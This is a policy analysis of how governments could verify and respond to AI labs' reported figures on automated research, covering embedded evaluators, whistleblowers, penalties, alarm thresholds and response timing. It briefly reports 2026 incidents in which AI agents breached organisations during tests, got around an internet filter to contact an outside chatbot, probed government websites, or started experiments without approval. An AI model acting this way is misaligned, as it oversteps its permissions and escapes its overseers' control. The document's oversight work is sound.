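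OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to check whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi considers the four organisations good choices but the terms weaker than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

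These first OpenAI assessments cover safeguards and model behaviour, so they will not verify how much research AI does or how much faster research has become. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine those questions. The study was separate from the embedded team's work and, according to thezvi, drew on data about headcount and spending on agents, and on about 15 interviews. A government that wants reliable figures should ensure that someone inside each company is responsible for checking them.

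Even embedded evaluators will miss a lot. About 30,000 agents are at work on one Anthropic platform at any moment, so each of the six METR employees would have 5,000 to watch. They too have to rely on samples, AI and what staff choose to tell them.

### Protecting people who speak up

An employee may know that a figure is misleading because they were in the meeting where someone decided how to calculate it. The government can learn this without access to the company if there is a confidential channel for reporting it and a law that protects people who use that channel.

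In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and such fear could make evaluators less effective whatever the reason for the dismissals. Clear rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would protect both the staff and the company's secrets.

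California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but only staff responsible for critical safety risks who report a danger of catastrophe or a violation of the act. An engineer who knows that a reported automation share is too low may not qualify. A reporting law should therefore protect anyone, including contractors, who tells the government in good faith that a filing is materially misleading, even if they turn out to be wrong.

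Whistleblowers can reveal only what they have noticed. As agents take over more of the work, fewer people will know how any part of it was done, so this check will become weaker. Some whistleblowers will misunderstand what they saw or hold a grudge, so the government needs inspectors who can investigate their claims.

### Penalties for false statements

Penalties make lying less attractive, but how large they must be depends on the chance of discovery. If a false figure saves a company from a delay that would cost $200 million, and there is a 20% chance that anyone finds out, the fine must exceed $1 billion for lying to lose money on average. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small. Personal liability could help. American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports since 2002 and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. A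 similar rule could cover filings on automated research.

Proving that someone lied usually requires the most intrusive access, to drafts and private messages. Aldermoor's new way of counting would be an innocent mistake if staff had adopted it to match another company's method and forgotten to mention it, but fraud if a manager had written that the share needed to stay below a limit. A company can, in good faith, be wrong by a factor of two when estimating something like acceleration, so the law should punish hiding contrary evidence or misdescribing the calculation, but not an estimate that later proves wrong.

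### Who would do the checking for the government

A government can't leave all the checking to non-profits that companies choose and can exclude. But CAISI, the American centre that would probably do the work, has a budget of roughly $10 million, below the $84 million a year that Fist and colleagues propose. The non-profit METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026.

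Thorough checking would cost roughly $20 million a year, which is twice CAISI's present budget but less than a quarter of the proposed one. Six examiners at each of five companies would cost $12 million, assuming $400,000 per examiner with overheads. If examiners at every company also used as much AI each quarter as METR did in the Hugging Face investigation, that would add $8 million. This excludes the people the government would still need to write definitions and interpret filings, and competition from the companies could push salaries higher.

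Requiring security clearances could slow the recruitment of examiners. In the United States, clearances generally require citizenship, which many AI researchers lack, and the background checks can take months. Most of the records behind a filing are commercial secrets rather than classified, so a strict confidentiality agreement should be enough for most examiners. A few would need clearance, for example to use the results of the government's classified hacking tests or intelligence about attempts to steal a model. Anyone who checks the reports also becomes a target for thieves. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of an access key for public models, though it believes no sensitive information got out.

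Technology may eventually replace some of the examiners. Fist and colleagues want CAISI and industry to develop ways to verify how companies use their chips, and to build a data centre where outsiders can confirm everything that happens. These measures would make it much harder to file false computing figures, but they would not show whether a person or an agent led a piece of research.

For now, Britain has a larger budget than the United States but depends on companies' consent, while the United States has legal authority over the companies but little capacity to use it. Some of the evidence already exists. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, which the company then redacted. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggests that Congress read the whole report. Congress could easily request it, but would need people who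 can evaluate what it receives.

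## How reported figures lead to a decision in time

Deciding how to respond to an alarming figure takes much less time if a government has settled the procedure beforehand. So far, the published figures have no agreed consequences, and no law requires anyone to act, however high a figure gets. When Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its research, it wanted to give society "an opportunity to decide how to use this information", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026).

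### From a figure to an action

Northmere, the invented company from the specimen filing, reported that AI led 38% of its research. Suppose the law fixes a trigger at 40% and Northmere's next filing gives 43%, with an error of up to 6 points either way. The agency could then take these steps:

1. Threshold: because 43% is above 40%, officials must open a case. They don't need anyone's permission.
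2. Confirmation: examiners rate a random sample of the work themselves, since the true share could be as low as 37%.
3. Review: specialists work out whether the rise is dangerous. They look at how much AI-written code people read, how many serious defects it contains and whether Northmere has loosened any controls.
4. Decision: a named official chooses an action that the law already permits and records the reasons.
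5. Reversal: the action ends on a fixed date unless the official renews it, or earlier if Northmere meets stated conditions.

The conditions for lifting a restriction need as much care as the trigger. Companies rarely take work back from agents, so a restriction that lasted until the share fell below 40% might never end. Northmere could instead have the restriction lifted by showing that people are once again reading at least 60% of AI-written changes and that serious defects have not become more common.

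The level for lifting a restriction should also be stricter than the level for imposing it. If officials imposed a restriction whenever people read less than 50% of changes and lifted it as soon as the share rose above 50%, measurement error alone could switch the restriction on and off every quarter.

### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold catches more dangerous cases but causes more false alarms. Suppose AI progress is either 1.5 times its old pace, which a government considers tolerable, or 2.5 times, which it considers dangerous. Suppose also that the measurement has a typical error of 0.5.

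| Rule for raising an alarm | Dangerous cases missed | False alarms when the pace is tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| One measurement above 2.25 | 31% | 7% |
| One measurement above 2.0 | 16% | 16% |
| One measurement above 1.75 | 7% | 31% |
| Two separate measurements above 1.75 | 13% | 10% |

A low threshold with a second measurement does better on both counts than a single measurement with a threshold of 2.0, but only if the two measurements have independent errors. A second team that used the same data and method would probably repeat the first team's mistake.

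If danger is rare, most alarms based on a single measurement will still be false. Suppose the pace is dangerous in 100 of 1,000 cases. Raising an alarm whenever a single measurement is above 1.75 would produce 93 correct alarms and 278 false ones. With a second measurement, 87 alarms would be correct and 86 false. An alarm that is wrong half the time is a good reason to send examiners to a company but a poor reason to shut down its research. A government should therefore set low thresholds for actions that burden a company little and high thresholds for actions that burden it heavily. The best threshold also depends on how much harm a missed danger and a needless restriction would do, as in the earlier example of expected losses.

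Officials can also combine indicators. A company where AI leads 60% of the research may be safe if people check the work carefully, and defects may rise because a company has hired inexperienced staff. But if AI leads a large share of the research and defects are rising, agents are probably producing more than people can check.

Suppose each of these two indicators, used alone, misses 20% of dangerous cases and raises a false alarm in 20% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both reduces false alarms to 4% but increases missed cases to 36%. Acting when either one gives a warning does the opposite. It makes sense for the government to ask questions after either warning and to impose conditions only after both.

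The combination also needs better data than Northmere filed. Its experts checked 400 changes a quarter, which is too few to distinguish a defect rate of 2% from one of 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise from one quarter to the next, they would have to check about 3,800 changes each quarter. At an hour per change, this would occupy seven or eight people full time. Acceleration also needs its own trigger, because a company could speed up dangerously while its defect rate stayed low.

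### Fixed triggers and official discretion

With a fixed trigger, officials can act quickly, companies can plan ahead, and a minister can't easily exempt a favoured company. However, the threshold may be badly chosen or become outdated as research changes, and companies can keep their reported figures just below it. An official with discretion can consider evidence that nobody foresaw, but can also keep putting off a decision to wait for another report, especially if the company is powerful.

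A fixed trigger with vague wording still leaves a lot to judgement. After the Hugging Face breach, Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over whether OpenAI's models had already reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked if finding an unknown vulnerability, escaping onto the internet and attacking another company did not meet it. The article also gave the opposing view that the threshold might require a more severe vulnerability, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system.

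It seems best for the figure to automatically start a review with a deadline, and for an official to choose the response. If the official has not decided within 30 days, a mild condition could take effect, such as monthly reports and a human check of every change to training code. Doing nothing would no longer be the easiest choice, and a false alarm would do little damage.

### The companies' own thresholds

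The largest developers have already written thresholds for automated research into their safety policies.

| Policy | Threshold | What the company plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly in large part because of automation | Stronger security, complete logs of critical development work, regular tests of Claude's behaviour, outside review of its risk report |
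| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | An AI research scientist better than any human one, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
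| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has substantially sped up progress compared with 2020–2024, for example doubled it, or could do the work of any Google team that improves AI at similar cost | Stronger protection against theft, and a documented safety argument before release or large-scale internal use |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines a doubled pace as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. The company compares its current pace with the pace it would expect without much AI help, and with the fastest pace it sustained without such help over at least three model generations. It also counts a doubling it expects but has not yet observed, so that it can act early.

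In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the company had stated in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. A law using such a threshold would have to specify which of the two it applies to.

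The decision may also have come late. If Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, as METR found plausible, the company took almost four months to recognise it. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* cites an earlier filing in which the company admitted that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately and might not notice one in time in future.

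The measures Anthropic planned for this situation do not include a slowdown. Its policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including security that could withstand well-resourced attackers. Anthropic commits to following these recommendations only where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Earlier versions of the policy committed it to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic changed this because it feared that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. UA.News adds that Anthropic was considering another revision to preserve human control over how it develops models.

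OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a stricter consequence but a much higher threshold. One condition is that a company makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. If "several months" means three, the company would have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it met the condition. The other condition, a superhuman AI research scientist, could give earlier warning. But *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never says how such a system would differ from today's models, which already outperform people at some narrow tasks.

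The same critique notes that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-5.5 lists outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. It proposes that independent bodies decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, since OpenAI has a strong commercial interest in continuing. Anthropic also leaves the final judgement to its own people, the chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy. A government could use the companies' definitions, but it should have its own examiners apply them.

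### Why companies paused in 2026

Companies paused some of their work between July and September 2026 because of incidents and hacking tests. None of the pauses they announced was a response to a figure on how much AI research was automated.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. The company paused all work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra's hacking ability was one reason for the pause, and the Hugging Face breach in July was another.

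On 18 August, OpenAI cited the breach and the early evidence about Astra in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run of this kind, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026). That run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold.

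OpenAI had therefore restricted its work 25 days before it was sure. It had also tied the end of the pause to a condition rather than a date. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese says that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. A government could also restrict work before it is sure and tie the end of the restriction to a condition.

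Anthropic wrote in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its models had breached three organisations during tests. In September, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India reported that this pause followed a 20 September incident in which an agent got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

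These cases show that a company can stop some of its work within days. But companies, like legislators, have reacted to specific events rather than to rising percentages, and the companies decided for themselves what to stop and when it was safe to resume.

### What a government could do

A government has several options between asking for more information and stopping the research.

| Action | Figures it would need | Main objection |
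|---|---|---|
| More frequent reports | The figures that raised the alarm, monthly or weekly | They don't reduce the danger, and short periods make measurement error relatively larger |
| Safety conditions on further development | Share of work that people check, defects, share of agent activity monitored | Companies may meet the conditions only on paper |
| Limit on the rate of capability growth | Scores of unreleased models on the same tests | Scores are imprecise, and companies can hold them down |
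| Moving resources away from the riskiest research | Computing power and staff for each activity | Risky and useful research overlap |
| Suspension | Evidence of a specific severe danger, and a list of all running jobs | A mistake does great damage, and foreign rivals can continue |

Safety conditions can hinder research even when they work. OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing power, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If that means 20% on top of the work it monitors, the same chips can do about 17% less research. Chan and colleagues suggest another condition, that AI research take place in isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection. This would make it harder for agents to reach other organisations, but researchers would lose convenient access to outside tools and data.

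A speed limit is hard to enforce fairly. Suppose the law set the limit at 7.5 index points a quarter, the doubled pace in the earlier example. With that example's typical error of 2 points, a company that really gained 6 points would appear to break the limit 23% of the time. A company far behind the leaders could also break it just by catching up, so the limit should apply only to models that would be better than any existing one.

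Limits on what goes into the research are easier to check. Bodkin and colleagues mention proposals by Lifland and colleagues to cap the computing power used for research on new capabilities and to make companies wait before they use a new model for AI research. At this year's pace of releases, a three-month wait would leave a leading company's research agents nearly two models behind. Officials could use the wait to examine the new model. The objection is that the agents used in safety research would also be out of date.

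Fist and colleagues have the most developed plan for redirecting resources. A government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to other work, such as serving customers, building applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. AI could still improve much faster than it does today, because the plan is mainly meant to prevent leaps like that of Claude Mythos from happening every day.

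The Institute for Progress version of the report gives examples of possible thresholds, without recommending any of them:

- a certain rate of improvement from one model to the next
- an efficient method for breaking a widely used encryption system
- a design for a biological weapon that someone could make cheaply with equipment already on sale
- misbehaviour by AI that causes a certain amount of harm over a period of time

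All of the thresholds except the rate of improvement would be crossed only after a danger has arrived. Moving researchers to defence once an AI can break common encryption would still help, but it would be late. A government would need earlier warning signs for each danger, such as success against weakened versions of the encryption. Stronger defences would also let the government set the thresholds higher.

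Fist and colleagues want CAISI to draft guidelines now with companies and outside experts. If a threshold were passed, officials would consider moving resources but would not have to move them. The guidelines would also cover how to keep the companies commercially viable. One kind of support the report suggests is contracts that subsidise computing power for teams working on alignment.

Subsidies alone would soon become expensive. Northmere's research agents used 56 million chip-hours in a quarter. At an invented price of $2.50 per chip-hour, paying for half of that would cost $70 million a quarter, while CAISI's proposed annual budget is $84 million. The government would therefore need another way to persuade companies, such as conditions on permits or public contracts.

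The activities are also hard to separate. If a company moves chips from research to serving customers, it earns more money for later research. A tool that helps people understand a model can make it safer and also show them how to improve it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks, particularly if a government regulated badly. They do not think that present levels of automation justify moving resources, and they reject any measure that would systematically put careful companies at a disadvantage.

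Suspension works fastest but requires the strongest evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, suspension would require an imminent catastrophic risk, which acceleration alone probably would not establish. The Institute for Progress report argues that a government could enforce limits at home through ordinary legal threats. The technology to verify an agreement with China is much less ready, and by optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on it.

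### How much delay matters

Suppose AI capability, measured by the length of tasks a model can complete, doubles every four months, so that it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) in t months. The table compares a routine procedure with one a government has prepared in advance.

| Step | Routine procedure | Prepared procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the end of the reporting period | 1.5 months on average | None |
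| Filing | 1.5 months | 0.2 months (four business days) |
| Analysis | 2 months | 0.5 months, by a standing team |
| Decision | 6 months | 1 month, with powers already granted |
| Total | 11 months | 1.7 months |
| Growth in capability | 6.7-fold | 1.3-fold |

If a company's best model could complete eight-hour tasks when the change happened, it could complete 54-hour tasks by the end of the routine procedure and 11-hour tasks by the end of the prepared one. The 6.7-fold increase in task length under the routine procedure doesn't mean that the model would be 6.7 times as dangerous. A capability index that rises 15 points a year would rise about 14 points during the routine procedure and 2 points during the prepared one.

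Faster decisions would help most. Reporting monthly instead of quarterly would shorten the routine procedure by only one month, and capability would still grow 5.7-fold. If officials already had the necessary powers and decided in one month instead of six, growth would fall to 2.8-fold even with quarterly reports. Six months is optimistic if a legislature first has to pass a law.

The prepared procedure starts only when the company notices the change. Northmere took 17 days to notice that its agents were starting far more experiments without approval. That delay raises the total to about 2.3 months and capability growth to 1.5-fold. Waiting for a second quarterly report as confirmation would add three months to the routine procedure, and capability would grow more than elevenfold. Examiners should therefore confirm an alarming figure by taking a new sample immediately.

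A slow government also has to set its threshold lower. Suppose officials want to act before AI can complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. With the routine procedure, they would have to raise the alarm when AI could do tasks that take a person 24 hours, but with the prepared one they could wait until it could do tasks of about 120 hours. They would have better evidence by then and raise fewer false alarms.

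The calculation assumes a steady doubling time. If automated research cut the doubling time to two months, capability would grow 45-fold during the routine procedure and 1.8-fold during the prepared one. The acceleration that a procedure is meant to catch could therefore make it too slow, even if it is fast enough today.

### What speed costs

A team with two weeks to analyse a figure will make mistakes that it would have avoided in two months. A mistaken order could be very expensive for the company. Even a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last almost as long as the usual gap between a leading company's releases. The company's rivals could overtake it in that time, and some customers might not come back.

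Powers to act quickly would also make favouritism easier. An official who could use confidential figures to stop a company within days could threaten one that had criticised the government, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the figures justified the order.

Several safeguards would add little delay. The same thresholds should apply to every company, and the examiners who confirm a figure should not report to the official who decides. Orders should expire after a few weeks unless the official renews them with new evidence. The company should be able to go to a judge within days, and a committee of the legislature should see the confidential figures at once. A government could also let officials impose mild conditions quickly but require a court's approval for a long suspension.

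Rehearsals could reduce mistakes without slowing the real decision. According to the Institute for Progress report, planning for the day after a leap in capabilities is more valuable than following the resulting guidelines to the letter. Officials could also test their proposed triggers on old company records, without telling the examiners what happened next. Anthropic, for example, would have met a trigger of 20% AI-led work by August 2026. Monthly records might show how much earlier it met the trigger, and whether its other figures would have confirmed the result.
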